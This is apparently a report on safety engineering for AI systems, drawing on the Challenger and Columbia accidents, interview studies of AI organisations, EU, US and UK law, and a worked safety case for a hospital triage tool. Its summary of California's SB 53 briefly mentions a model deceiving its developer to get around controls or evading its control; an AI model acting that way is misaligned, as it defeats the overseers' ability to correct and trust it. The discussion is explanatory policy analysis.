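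One of NASA's checks probably increased the damage. Before a launch, technicians pumped air into the joint to test the rings for leaks. The air could blow holes in the protective putty and give hot gas a path to the rubber. Only one of the first nine flights had O-ring damage in a joint between segments. After NASA raised the test pressure to 200 pounds per square inch, more than half of the flights did. Mulloy agreed that the test was one cause of the holes, but NASA kept the higher pressure because a test at lower pressure might miss a ring that did not seal.

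### The night before the launch

Forecasters predicted freezing weather for Challenger's launch. Thiokol's engineers advised against launching below 53°F, the temperature of the coldest earlier flight. NASA managers disputed the advice, and Thiokol's managers withdrew it.

To judge the effect of cold, the managers looked only at flights with damaged rings. Those flights had launched at 53°F to 75°F, with no obvious pattern. A pattern appears only when the undamaged flights are included. All 4 flights at 63°F or below had damage, compared with 3 of the 20 flights at 66°F or above. If temperature had made no difference, the chance that the four coldest flights would all be among the seven damaged ones would have been about 1 in 300.

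Challenger's joints were at about 31°F, so the earlier flights were a poor guide to this launch. Thiokol had tested how quickly a squeezed O-ring springs back when the metal around it moves. At 100°F, the ring stayed in contact with the metal. At 50°F, it lost contact and had not regained it after ten minutes, when the engineers stopped the test.

The Commission found that the senior managers who approved the launch were unaware of the recent O-ring problems, Thiokol's original advice and its engineers' continuing opposition. It thought they would very probably have postponed the launch if they had known all the facts. It also reported that nobody had invited a safety representative to the teleconference between Marshall and Thiokol. According to *Power to Explore*, a history of the Marshall center, the Commission concluded that managers one level down knew, or should have known, that the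 joints were hazardous, and did not tell senior officials. Senior managers may therefore estimate a risk as low only because bad news has not reached them.

### Normalization of deviance

In her 1996 study of the Challenger launch decision, the sociologist Diane Vaughan found that NASA managers had largely followed the safety rules, although many people assumed they had knowingly broken them to keep to the launch schedule. Engineers and managers would find something unexpected, analyse it, and agree that the risk was acceptable. When the next flight returned safely, the new condition became the standard for judging later damage. Vaughan called this process the "normalization of deviance". Each step looked reasonable to the people taking it, though few of them would have accepted the final result at the start.

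Much of the Commission's evidence fits her account. Managers obtained the waiver NASA required to fly without a backup seal, and they held the required review before every flight. But Marshall broke NASA's rules by not reporting the launch constraint to the next level of the programme. In December 1985, Thiokol asked NASA to close the O-ring problem in its tracking system, although nobody had fixed it. Asked why, Thiokol's Brian Russell told the Commission, "Because I was asked to do it."

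If Vaughan is right, replacing a few reckless managers would not have prevented the accident. People can follow every procedure and still end up with a dangerous system if the procedures allow them to relax a limit each time they exceed it.

Feynman found a similar change in the rules for the main engines. NASA had adopted the Federal Aviation Administration's practice of running two sample engines for twice the certified time without a failure, and the FAA counted a cracked turbine blade as a failure. Inspectors then found cracks after the equivalent of 1,375 seconds at full power. NASA set the limit at that same time, which left no margin, and later tests produced cracks at 1,150 seconds. Some people argued that only a blade that broke completely should count as a failure, a definition under which no engine had ever failed.

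Feynman accepted that this argument might be correct. If cracks always grow slowly, inspectors can replace a blade before it breaks, so a crack is only a maintenance problem. But he asked how well anybody knew that cracks always grow slowly. Engineers can justify relaxing a rule when they understand the fault well enough to predict it, but they do not gain that understanding from a run of flights on which the fault did no harm.

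The shuttle's flight software was a good counterexample. A separate group tested it like a suspicious customer and treated every error as serious. They found only about six unexpected errors in the whole history of the program. Managers had recently suggested cutting back these expensive tests, saying they were unnecessary so late in the shuttle's history. Feynman opposed this because even small changes to one part of the software could cause errors in another.

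NASA lost a second shuttle, Columbia, on 1 February 2003. During launch, a piece of insulating foam had broken off the fuel tank and damaged a wing. Hot gas entered the wing as the shuttle returned to Earth, and all seven astronauts died. Foam had come off on many earlier flights, although the design did not allow for it, and managers had come to see it as a repair problem. The board that investigated the accident concluded that NASA had not fixed the institutional causes of the Challenger disaster and had never set up a truly independent safety office. Before this accident, the shuttle had flown 87 times since Challenger without a loss, but a shuttle with a 1 in 100 risk of loss on each flight would have had a 42% chance of matching that record.

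### Launch pressure and bad news in AI organisations

No research on AI organisations compares engineers' and managers' estimates of risk as directly as Feynman did. The research consists mainly of small interview studies, which can show that a problem exists but not how common it is.

In the largest of these studies, *From plane crashes to algorithmic harm*, Rismani, Shelby and colleagues (2022) interviewed 30 people at six companies in the summer of 2022 about how they handled the social and ethical risks of machine learning. Many interviewees reviewed products they did not control, and described product teams that managers judged by launches and new features. One ethics analyst said it was hard to get such teams to fix problems because "they just want to launch the product". Some companies let teams choose whether to have an ethics review.

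These accounts come mostly from people whose job is to find problems. Eleven of the interviewees were researchers, nine were analysts or advisers, eight were managers and only two were engineers. People who look for problems may overstate how often others ignore them, and product managers might understate it.

Martelaro, Smith and Zilovic (2022), in *Exploring Opportunities in Usable Hazard Analysis Processes for AI Engineering*, found that some organisations had a reason not to look for hazards, because a company that has identified a danger may be easier to blame if somebody gets hurt. Fear of liability probably affected the study too. The researchers approached 37 people and got eight interviews, and two of those people asked to see the questions first so they could get approval to answer. One interviewee described a company with a better incentive, which paid employees a bonus if a failure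 they had warned about later occurred. The bonus rewards people for reporting real dangers, but it pays nothing when a warning leads somebody to prevent the failure.

In *Integral system safety for machine learning in the public sector*, Delfos, Zuiderwijk and colleagues (2024) interviewed 12 professionals at ten Dutch government organisations, including data scientists, managers and outside supervisors. One manager saw the risk in "the gap between the knowledge of analysts and decision-makers". A data scientist explained why people stop questioning a system: "It has been working for years, so why should I criticize?" Another said that the political reaction to one mistake still made it hard to develop algorithms openly four years later. Punishing people for disclosing errors may therefore give a government a cleaner record while making its systems more dangerous.

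None of the Dutch interviewees mentioned that systems tend to become riskier over time. Delfos and colleagues see this as a gap in the interviewees' thinking, but the evidence is weak because the interviewers asked about risks in general and did not raise this one. The researchers also began with a list of concepts from Leveson's work and sorted the answers by it, which made them likely to find support for her approach.

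Kroll and colleagues use cases outside AI to show how companies disregard unwelcome findings. Silicon Valley Bank's risk department changed the assumptions in its model after a stress test showed that rising interest rates would hurt the bank. The bank collapsed about two and a half years later, after rates had risen. At Meta, the chief operating officer named her conference room "Only Good News". Frances Haugen, a former employee, testified that the company ignored its own research on Instagram's effects on teenage girls. Kroll and colleagues think AI developers are repeating these mistakes when they reward releases and growth but give safety reviewers no power to stop a launch.

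Their examples make this plausible, but they chose those cases because something went wrong. Many organisations rush their work and dislike bad news without causing a disaster, and a list of disasters cannot show how much these habits raise the risk. Their proposed remedy, appointing an official critic, also has limits, which they acknowledge. It does little if colleagues see the criticism as a formality. Thiokol's engineers were sincere critics who knew the subject, and managers still overruled them.

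### Machine-learning engineers and safety engineers

Engineers also differ among themselves in how they judge risk. Those who build machine-learning models usually begin by measuring the model. One engineer interviewed by Rismani and colleagues described testing a model much like any other software, for accuracy, precision and recall, with tests for social risks added separately on each project. When engineers found a problem, they tended to look for a technical fix, such as retraining the model or filtering its outputs.

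Safety engineers start with the harm they want to prevent and work back to everything that could contribute to it. Rismani and colleagues showed their interviewees two methods for doing this. Failure mode and effects analysis involves listing the ways each part could fail and scoring each one for severity, frequency and ease of detection. STPA, which Leveson developed alongside her accident model, is a way to find unsafe interactions between the parts, including the people. The interviewees liked the structure of both methods, but one product manager said they were "so far from where our engineering culture is at". These were only first impressions, because none of the interviewees was a safety engineer and each method was introduced in about five minutes.

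Machine-learning engineers have some good reasons to doubt that the older methods will transfer. One researcher in the study pointed out that a large model has no clear internal boundaries, which makes it hard to list its functions and ask how each could fail. Others asked how an analyst would handle a model with no defined use. Probabilities are also hard to estimate without a count of past failures, which Feynman had for rockets. For some social risks, another researcher said, "you don't know if it's 10% likely, 90% likely".

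A safety engineer needs information about a system to adapt a method to it. One systems engineer told Martelaro and colleagues that other engineers withheld details because they did not consider the safety team "technical enough". Another interviewee had seen companies look for hazards in individual models but ignore the product around them. *Requirements Nobody Wrote Down* (2026) followed a public-sector machine-learning project for 15 months and found that it had requirements nobody had written down. An engineer who joins such a project later has no document to check the system against, and a manager may not notice when the system stops meeting its requirements.

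### The case for going ahead

Every large system has known faults, and somebody has to decide which ones to accept. Managers are easy to criticise for those decisions after an accident. Eight of the nine shuttle flights in 1985 had some sign of heat or gas reaching an O-ring or a nearby seal, and all nine crews returned safely. Engineers also gave managers no single clear warning. Those at Marshall and Thiokol disagreed for years about how far the joint opened. In August 1985, program managers from both organisations told NASA's headquarters that the seals were a critical problem but that it was safe to keep flying.

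Grounding the shuttle would also have meant a long delay. After the accident, NASA needed 32 months to redesign the boosters and fly again. A manager who grounded the shuttle in 1985 would have had to defend a similar delay without a disaster to point to. These are fair arguments for continuing to fly that year, but they do little to justify launching on a freezing morning, when NASA could have waited for warmer weather.

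Delay can kill people as well as cost money. Suppose a hospital without a dose checker has 20 overdoses a year, and a new program should reduce that to 5. If the hospital spends another year testing the program before using it, it would have 15 overdoses that the program could have prevented. A manager therefore accepts a risk whether they approve the program now or wait.

Many AI companies try to avoid this choice by releasing a system gradually, which OpenAI calls "iterative deployment". Its main advantage is that it exposes the system to things real users do that no tester thought of. If the hospital first tries the program for two months on one of ten similar wards, it fails to prevent only about two overdoses on the other wards that the program could have prevented. Suppose the program has a hidden fault that would cause 100 extra overdoses a year across the hospital. In two months,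 the fault would cause about 17 overdoses if every ward used the program, but fewer than 2 if only the trial ward did. The hospital would have about an 80% chance of seeing at least one during the trial.

A trial like this finds only faults that do harm fairly often. A fault that would kill one patient in the hospital every ten years would almost certainly go unnoticed. The hospital also has to be able to undo the release. An AI company can withdraw a model that runs on its own computers, but it cannot recall one that people have already downloaded.

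The shuttle shows that even good feedback may not help. NASA released it gradually, in a sense, by flying a few missions a year and inspecting the boosters afterwards. The inspections revealed the fault on the second flight, but managers then used later flights as a reason to tolerate more damage. Kroll and colleagues argue that people are more likely to act on a warning if the organisation has agreed beforehand to treat it as decisive, so that nobody has to win the argument each time. The hospital could decide before its trial to suspend the program after two overdoses on the ward, and give the head pharmacist the power to do so.

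Gradual release also exposes people to a system before anyone knows how dangerous it is, so those people need an honest estimate of the risk. Feynman compared astronauts to test pilots, who should know their risks, and did not demand that NASA make the shuttle as safe as an airliner. He objected to NASA encouraging ordinary citizens, such as the schoolteacher Christa McAuliffe, who died on Challenger, to fly as though the shuttle were already that safe.

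## What laws and public bodies mean by a safe AI system

A company or agency that sets its own limit on risk can also relax it, as NASA did with the O-rings. Laws can take that choice away. Some require the remaining risk to be acceptable, some require a system to perform well, and some require a response after an incident, so a maker can meet one requirement and fail another.

The table compares six official texts: the European Union's AI Act, the AI Risk Management Framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, the US law on vehicle safety, California's SB 53 on the most capable AI models, and the accord that six AI companies signed with President Trump in September 2026.

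| Text | Operative words | What it requires | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 9 | residual risk "is judged to be acceptable" | acceptable risk | applies from December 2027 or August 2028 |
| AI Act, Article 15 | "an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity" | performance | same dates as Article 9 |
| AI Act, Article 73 | providers "shall report any serious incident" | response to incidents | applies on paper, with little effect yet |
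| NIST framework | no state in which life, health, property or the environment "is endangered" | acceptable risk, with performance listed separately | voluntary |
| Automated Vehicles Act | as safe as "careful and competent human drivers", or safer | acceptable risk, set by comparison | passed; full scheme planned for late 2027 |
| US vehicle law | protection against "unreasonable risk of accidents" | acceptable risk, usually enforced after incidents | in force |
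| SB 53 | "foreseeable and material risk" of a catastrophe | published risk plans and incident reports | in force since January 2026 |
| White House accord | internal controls, audits, board oversight | a management process | voluntary; first deadline 31 December 2026 |

### Acceptable risk in the EU AI Act

The AI Act does not define "safe", "harm" or "acceptable" among the 68 definitions listed on the European Commission's *Article 3* page. It defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity, in nearly the same words as the ISO/IEC guide. It defines performance as "the ability of an AI system to achieve its intended purpose". Under this definition, a program that ranks job applicants exactly as its maker intended performs well even if it harms the applicants.

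The strictest duties cover only "high-risk" systems. A system can be high-risk because it is used for a listed purpose, such as recruitment or law enforcement, or because it is a safety component of a regulated product that needs an outside assessment, such as a medical device. According to the European Commission's *Frequently Asked Questions*, officials drafting the Act expected about 85% of AI systems to face no requirements.

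The European Union's amendment, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), narrowed the meaning of "safety component". A component now counts if it is meant to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety or property, or if its failure would endanger any of these. The dose checker qualifies on both grounds. Software that only speeds up a pharmacy's paperwork does not qualify, unless a fault in it could hurt a patient.

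For high-risk systems, the European Commission's *Article 9* page describes requirements that closely follow safety engineering. The provider, usually the company that develops the system, must identify the known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. It must then estimate these risks, including those from foreseeable misuse, and reduce them, first through design, then through protective measures, and finally through information and training. The remaining risk must be acceptable both for each hazard and for the system as a whole. Without the second condition, a system with forty medium risks could pass if each were acceptable on its own.

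Article 9 doesn't set a numerical limit on acceptable risk or specify who judges whether a risk is acceptable. In practice, the provider judges first and a regulator may dispute that judgement later. Providers must also test against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds", which they choose themselves but must define before testing. A provider that decides in advance that its dose checker may miss one overdose in ten meets the timing requirement, though a regulator could still reject the figure.

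The EU AI Act is also unclear about cost. The European Commission's original proposal would have required providers to reduce risks as far as possible, which critics called unworkable. The final version requires reductions "in as far as technically feasible" through design, but doesn't settle whether a provider may leave out a feasible safeguard that costs far more than it is worth. British law uses the test of gross disproportion to decide this. *Risk reasonableness and residual harm under the EU AI Act* draws on the British approach and proposes matching the strictness of the Act's duties to how severe and how uncertain each risk is. The proposal is sensible, but until regulators or courts adopt such a test, two careful providers could interpret the Act differently and spend very different amounts on safety.

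Article 9 covers only risks that a provider can reasonably reduce through design or technical information. The dose checker's maker can tell hospitals that its tests assumed a pharmacist would check every order, but it can't stop a hospital from dismissing the pharmacist. The Act separately requires the hospital to follow the instructions and assign competent people to oversee the system.

### Accuracy and incident reports in the same Act

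The European Commission's *Article 15* page describes a separate duty on accuracy. Providers must reach an "appropriate" level of accuracy and declare it, with the "relevant accuracy metrics", in the instructions for use. Because Articles 9 and 15 both apply, a provider cannot answer a question about residual risk with an accuracy figure alone.

The dose checker's maker might try to satisfy Article 15 by printing "99% accurate" in the manual. A regulator could reasonably reply that the relevant metrics for this product are how many dangerous doses it approves and how many safe ones it blocks. Article 15's wording permits that reading but does not clearly require it, so much depends on the technical standards that European bodies are still writing. Article 15 also requires developers of systems that keep learning after sale to guard against biased outputs becoming training data, which is how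 bias could return to the crime-prediction software in Dobbe's example.

The Act has separate rules for incidents. A serious incident is one that leads, directly or indirectly, to a death or serious harm to health, serious harm to property or the environment, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights. Under the rules on the European Commission's *Article 73* page, the provider must report a serious incident to the national authority as soon as it establishes a link to the AI system or a reasonable likelihood of one. The report is due no later than 15 days after the provider or the user becomes aware of the incident, with shorter limits of 10 days for a death and 2 days for disrupted infrastructure or a widespread infringement.

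Serious-incident reports under Article 73 of the EU AI Act will miss much of what goes wrong. A dangerous dose that a pharmacist catches is not a serious incident, because it harms no one. One that reaches the patient is reportable only if it kills or seriously harms them. For AI in medical devices, Article 73 requires reports only of breaches of fundamental rights, since device makers already report deaths and injuries under other EU rules. A dose checker that counts as a medical device could therefore have no reports under the AI Act even if patients had died.

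The European Commission's *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025) lists early detection of risks as one aim of incident reports. Reports of near misses would serve that aim better than reports of deaths. But requiring a report of every near miss would overwhelm regulators and might lead hospitals to stop recording them. A yearly count of near misses from each provider would be a less laborious way to detect a program that was getting worse.

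### What applies now in Europe

The EU AI Act's definition of risk has applied since February 2025, but its duty to make risk acceptable does not apply yet. EU legislators postponed the main high-risk rules, including Articles 9 and 15, because the technical standards and national authorities were not ready. They will apply from 2 December 2027 (16 months later than first planned) to systems with a listed use, such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 (12 months later) to AI in regulated products, such as medical devices.

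The start of Article 73's reporting duty is harder to date. FPF's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026), from the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank, confirms that the amendments left the Act's general application date of 2 August 2026 unchanged. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, a law firm's summary, says the postponement covers only Chapter III. Article 73 is in Chapter IX, so the reporting duty seems to have started on that date. But it applies only to high-risk systems, and the rules that classify a system as high-risk are in the postponed chapter. A provider could therefore plausibly argue that it has nothing to report until December 2027.

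The guidance that might clarify this is also late. The Act required it by August 2025, and the European Commission published a draft that September. Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank, still listed it as a draft after the 2026 amendments.

General-purpose models come under different rules. Since August 2025, developers of those that pose a "systemic risk" have had to report serious incidents, but the European Commission's draft guidance (2025) does not cover these reports. Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky*, argues that a 2026 incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, was reportable under the Act but that future incidents may not be. Regulators can also ask questions without waiting for a report, and Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, writes that the Commission has questioned OpenAI and Anthropic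 about safety incidents.

Older systems may never have to meet the high-risk rules. If a provider sold even one unit of a model before the start date, it can keep selling identical units without meeting the new requirements until it significantly changes the design. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless. Requiring a changed system to meet the rules is reasonable, since its old record may no longer apply. But the exemption also gives a provider a reason not to change an old design, even when it knows a change would make the product safer.

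### "Safe" and "valid and reliable" in the NIST framework

In January 2023, NIST published a framework to help organisations manage AI risks. It lists seven characteristics of trustworthy AI, the first of which, "valid and reliable", includes accuracy. The framework lists "safe" separately and takes its definition from an international technical specification, which says that a system should not, under defined conditions, put people, property or the environment in danger.

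NIST treats validity and reliability as the base for the other characteristics, which fits the evidence that accuracy contributes to safety but does not establish it. The phrase "under defined conditions" limits a safety claim to those conditions. A hospital that moves the dose checker from adult wards to a children's ward has changed the conditions, so it needs new evidence.

Read literally, the borrowed definition is stricter than the engineering one, because it rules out any dangerous state rather than an unacceptable amount of risk. But the framework's practical steps allow some risk, as the engineering definition does. Before release, an organisation should show that the residual risk "does not exceed the risk tolerance". NIST leaves that tolerance to the organisation and any laws that apply to it, so two companies could both follow the framework while one accepted a hundred times the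 risk of the other.

### Careful drivers and unreasonable risk

Road law comes closer to naming a level of risk. Under Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, a vehicle drives itself "safely" if it travels to an "acceptably safe standard". That definition would be circular on its own, but the Act also requires ministers to publish a statement of safety principles. These principles must aim to make authorised vehicles at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and to make roads safer overall than they would be without those vehicles.

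The second aim is a positive risk balance. The first aim, which compares the system with careful and competent drivers, is harder to meet than a comparison with all drivers because it excludes people driving drunk or texting. It is also harder to measure, because nobody publishes a crash rate for careful and competent drivers. Courts already use a similar phrase to decide whether somebody drove carelessly on a particular occasion, but they judge the driving itself and don't rely on statistics. A regulator will have to calculate a rate, perhaps by removing crashes that involved drink, drugs, phones or speeding from the national figures, and each choice about what to remove will change the resulting rate.

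US law defines motor vehicle safety as performance that protects the public against unreasonable risk of accidents, and of death or injury when accidents happen. Congress gave no figure for "unreasonable". According to Koopman and Widen, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) applies the standard by checking that vehicles pass federal tests, most of which cover conventional features rather than automated driving. It can also demand a recall for a safety defect, which it usually identifies from a pattern of crashes or other losses.

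In one such pattern, vehicles using automated driving repeatedly collided with emergency vehicles. By the time of an investigation and first recall, there had been at least 14 crashes, 15 injuries and one death. In these crashes, the system typically operated outside the conditions it was designed for and did too little to keep drivers watching the road. The eventual recall did not depend on a fault that engineers could reproduce on demand.

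NHTSA can act on a defect before anyone is hurt. A US appeals court held in 1975 that a vehicle has a defect if a part suffers "a significant number of failures" in normal use, even if those failures hurt no one. In 2022, Tesla recalled software that let its cars roll through stop signs at up to 5.6 mph, although it knew of no crash that the feature had caused. That flaw was easy to identify because anyone could read the rule in the software and see that it broke traffic law. A flaw hidden in a neural network can't be read this way, so people will usually notice it first through the repeated harm it causes.

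A good overall record does not protect a company from a recall. Koopman and Widen point out that NHTSA has not historically based its decisions on whether a vehicle reduces net risk. Waymo's cars had far fewer serious crashes than human drivers, but the company still recalled software in December 2025 after its cars had passed stopped school buses. The recall does not contradict the crash record, because a car can be much safer than human drivers and still have a particular fault that its maker could fix at little cost.

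### Definitions for the most capable models

Texts about the most capable models contain less about acceptable risk. The 2025 International AI Safety Report, which governments commissioned to inform policy, surveys evidence and sets no limits. It sorts risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. According to Dobbe, the report acknowledges the need for system safety methods, which cover management as well as engineering, but omits this need from its executive summary and concentrates on technical fixes.

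The 2026 edition keeps those three groups but shortens the third, systemic risks. The 2025 list included labour markets, the concentration of AI in a few firms and countries, the environment, privacy and copyright, while the 2026 list covers only labour markets and human autonomy. Dropping privacy from the list did not make any model better at protecting it, so comparing the two editions requires checking which harms each one counts.

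California's SB 53 applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and puts its heaviest duties on those with over $500 million in yearly revenue. It defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Only certain kinds of incident count, such as a model helping to make biological or chemical weapons, carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's control.

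SB 53 counts harm as catastrophic only if it comes from a single incident, which leaves out harm that builds up slowly. If 200 hospitals used the same chatbot for advice on doses and it caused one death in each, 200 people would die, but no single incident would come near the threshold. Other laws cover some of those deaths, and SB 53 was meant to be a narrow law on extreme events. A developer's report of no catastrophic risk under SB 53 therefore doesn't cover ordinary harm.

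SB 53 requires large developers to publish a plan for assessing and reducing catastrophic risk, follow that plan, and avoid misleading the public about it. They can be fined up to $1 million for a violation. The law doesn't set a maximum level of catastrophic risk. An earlier California bill, SB 1047, would have banned the release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024.

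The law's reporting rules are better designed than its thresholds. Developers must report a critical safety incident to the state within 15 days, or to an appropriate authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury. Most of the listed incidents involve actual harm. The exception is when a model deceives its own developer to get around controls, outside a test, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. The law therefore requires developers to report at least one kind of near miss, which Article 73 does not.

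The federal government has preferred agreements with companies. *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that the vice president praised the administration's choice to work with AI companies instead of regulating them. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord as voluntary and covering internal controls, audits and board oversight.

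*Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (The Jerusalem Post) reports that, after officials met the six companies, the White House announced that each would hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) adds that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX also set January dates for control standards and board reviews. Reuters gives 31 January 2027 as the date for minimum standards, a month after the deadline for hiring auditors. An auditor can check whether a company follows its own procedures, which is useful, but cannot judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable until someone sets a limit.

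China has announced plans but has not yet defined a safe AI system. Its economic planning agency said in November 2026 that the country would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI systems. Article 9 of the EU AI Act also covers the whole life cycle, so that phrase alone does not show whether China will regulate risk, performance or incidents.

### Acting on foreseeable risk or waiting for harm

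These differences reflect a dispute over how much evidence a government needs before it restricts an AI system. The EU's duty starts with "reasonably foreseeable" risks, while American vehicle regulators usually act on a pattern of losses. A bill that Anthropic circulated in the US Congress, and that Politico published in October 2026, would set an even higher standard for blocking a model. The Next Web reported that the government would have to show a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk.

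Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote both California bills, argues that legislators have too often waited for a technology to do harm and then regretted it. A group of experts convened by Governor Newsom and led by Fei-Fei Li, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar and Jennifer Tour Chayes made a strong argument for this position in 2025. They wrote that nobody needs to see a nuclear weapon explode to predict that it would do enormous damage. People can act before a harm has happened if they understand how it would come about.

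The comparison with nuclear weapons also shows a weakness in the argument. Physicists could calculate a bomb's energy from a well-tested theory, but no comparable theory predicts how likely an AI model is to help somebody make a biological weapon or to escape its developer's control. The argument is much stronger for a dose checker, because doctors know how an overdose kills, and a hospital can measure how many dangerous doses the program misses before any patient depends on it.

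In his book *Permissionless Innovation*, the American policy analyst Adam Thierer argues that innovation should be allowed by default, with courts and existing laws dealing with harms as they appear. He thinks policies built around worst cases prevent the best outcomes. The victims of a permitted product are easy to find, but people who would have benefited from a banned one rarely know it, so they don't complain. Vice President J. D. Vance similarly warned at the 2025 Paris AI summit that excessive regulation could kill a transformative industry just as it was taking off.

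Europe's experience gives some support to the case against regulating early. The EU passed detailed duties in 2024, before the standards needed to apply them existed, and then had to postpone them. Early rules can also target the wrong systems. In his veto message on SB 1047, Newsom objected that the bill singled out the largest and most expensive models when smaller, specialised ones might prove just as dangerous. He still supported acting early, writing that "we cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe to occur", and a year later he signed SB 53.

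Suppose an AI accident would kill 1,000 people and has a 1% chance of happening each year. That is ten expected deaths a year, but a government that waits for proof has a 74% chance of seeing no accident for 30 years. A precaution that halves the risk prevents five expected deaths a year. If society will spend £2 million to prevent a death, the precaution is worth up to £10 million a year, and if it costs less than that, waiting for an accident before adopting it would be a mistake.

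But if the true chance is 1 in 100,000 a year, the same precaution is worth only £10,000 a year. Thirty years without a disaster would hardly help anyone tell which estimate is right. Advocates of early action are therefore right that waiting teaches little about rare disasters, though a government can also waste a great deal of money on a guess, as their opponents point out. A practical approach is to act quickly on precautions that are cheap enough to be worthwhile under either estimate, or that help improve the estimate. Incident reports, outside tests and protection for employees who raise concerns are all cheap. Expensive precautions, such as a ban on releasing a useful model, should require better evidence.

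Waiting for harm before acting works better when harms are frequent, small and easy to trace, and when the maker can correct the product quickly. Faulty software in cars often meets these conditions, because crashes leave evidence and a company can update a whole fleet in days. Even then, people get hurt before the pattern is clear. Waiting works badly for models that people can download and keep, because the maker can't recall those copies.

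A government with a vague power to block "unsafe" models could use it against companies it disliked. Anthropic's proposed test would make that harder by requiring a court hearing with a demanding standard. Anthropic took a similar position in 2024, when it asked California to narrow the power that SB 1047 would have given the state to act before harm occurred.

The word "imminent" makes the test too narrow. A model with a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe each year would have a 26% chance of causing one within 30 years, but the catastrophe would never be imminent in the ordinary sense, so a court applying the test faithfully might never stop the model. Requiring the government to show a substantial risk, with its evidence and estimate open to challenge, would protect companies from arbitrary decisions without excluding such dangers. Safety advocates called the bill weaker than the main one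 already before Congress. Anthropic said it would rewrite the part that overrides state laws because the wording was "not precise enough".

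## How a claim of safety is argued, and whether a general-purpose model can meet it

A court, regulator or hospital board deciding whether an AI system is acceptable needs to see how the people who call it safe reached that conclusion from their evidence. Engineers in industries such as nuclear power set out this reasoning in a safety case.

### The parts of a safety case

A safety case begins with a top claim, which names a system, a use, the operating conditions and a limit on risk. The author then lists the hazards and argues that the design, the staff or other safeguards keep each one under control. Evidence, such as test results, supports each step. The author must also look for reasons the argument might be wrong, which safety engineers call "defeaters", and either answer each one or estimate the risk it leaves and get someone with authority to accept that risk.

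A common format for safety cases separates claims, arguments and evidence. "The tool misses no more than 10% of emergencies" is a claim, and a test on 100 emergency patients is evidence. The argument explains why the test supports the claim, for instance because the test patients resemble the hospital's own. The argument is easy to leave out, because a good test result beside a claim looks like proof.

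### A short case for the triage tool

Suppose the hospital chose Model B, the triage tool that missed 5 of 100 patients in danger. Its board decides that missed emergencies may kill no more than 1 in 50,000 of the patients it screens. A nurse looks over every patient the tool does not flag, and in trials with invented patients the nurses caught four emergencies in five. Of the patients whom both the tool and the nurse miss, one in ten dies. Then:

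risk of death per patient = share in danger × share the tool misses × share the nurses miss × share who die

= 0.01 × 0.05 × 0.2 × 0.1 = 1 in 100,000

This estimate is half the board's limit. The hospital can also work backward from the limit to a requirement for the tool, as Dong and colleagues recommend for systems with machine-learning parts. If the other three figures are right, the tool can miss up to 10% of emergencies and still meet the limit.

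| Part of the case | Content for the triage tool |
|---|---|
| Top claim | Missed emergencies kill no more than 1 in 50,000 patients screened |
| Use and conditions | Adults in the screening programme, about 1% of them in danger; a nurse checks everyone the tool does not flag; the software stays the same |
| Hazards | The tool and the nurse both miss an emergency; a doctor reaches a flagged patient too late |
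| Argument | The tool misses at most 10% of emergencies, the nurses miss at most a fifth of the rest, and doctors see every flagged patient in time |
| Evidence | Test on 10,000 patients; trials with nurses; two years of use without a death |
| Doubts | Few emergencies in the test; nurses may come to trust the tool too much; doctors may be too busy |

The calculation uses the share of emergencies that Model B misses, not its overall accuracy of 95%. The test included only 100 emergencies, and Model B missed 5 of them, so the hospital can be 95% confident only that the true share is below 10.2%, just over the 10% it can allow. If the hospital tested Model B on another 100 emergencies and it missed 5 of those too, the bound would fall to about 8%, and this part of the case would hold.

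The tool's allowed miss rate also depends on the nurses. If they miss a third of the emergencies that reach them, instead of a fifth, the tool can miss no more than 6%.

Suppose the hospital has screened 20,000 patients in two years and no missed emergency has killed anyone. By the rule of three, this rules out only risks above about 1 in 6,700. A tool with four times the permitted risk would still have a 20% chance of the same record. The record is worth including because it is good evidence against a complete failure. If the tool had stopped raising alarms altogether, there would have been about four deaths on average, and the chance of seeing none would have been about 2%.

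Neither the test nor the record shows that doctors can keep up with the tool's many alarms. The hospital needs separate evidence about the doctors' workload, and the maker of the tool cannot supply it.

### Indicators after release

A safety case can become wrong after the board accepts it. UL 4600, the standard for autonomous vehicles, therefore requires developers to track safety performance indicators. Each indicator is a measurement with a threshold, tied to a claim in the case. If the measurement crosses the threshold, the claim has lost its support, and the developer has to repair the design or the argument even if nobody has been hurt.

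The hospital could track the share of patients who turn out to be in danger. Its case assumes 1%, and by the formula the risk reaches the board's limit at 2%, so the hospital would set the threshold below 2%. It could also time how long flagged patients wait for a doctor. Every few months, it could slip invented patients into the nurses' lists and count how many emergencies the nurses miss.

Some indicators are ambiguous on their own. In an average year with 10,000 patients, the nurses should catch about four emergencies that the tool missed. If they catch none, the tool may have improved or the nurses may have stopped looking. The staged tests would help the hospital tell which has happened.

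Indicators cover only the hazards that somebody wrote into the case. If the case omits the possibility that a power cut erases the list of flagged patients, no threshold will warn the hospital when it happens. The hospital therefore needs incident reports too, and has to revise the case when one reveals a missing hazard. Dong and colleagues similarly propose re-estimating the key figures in their argument throughout a system's use.

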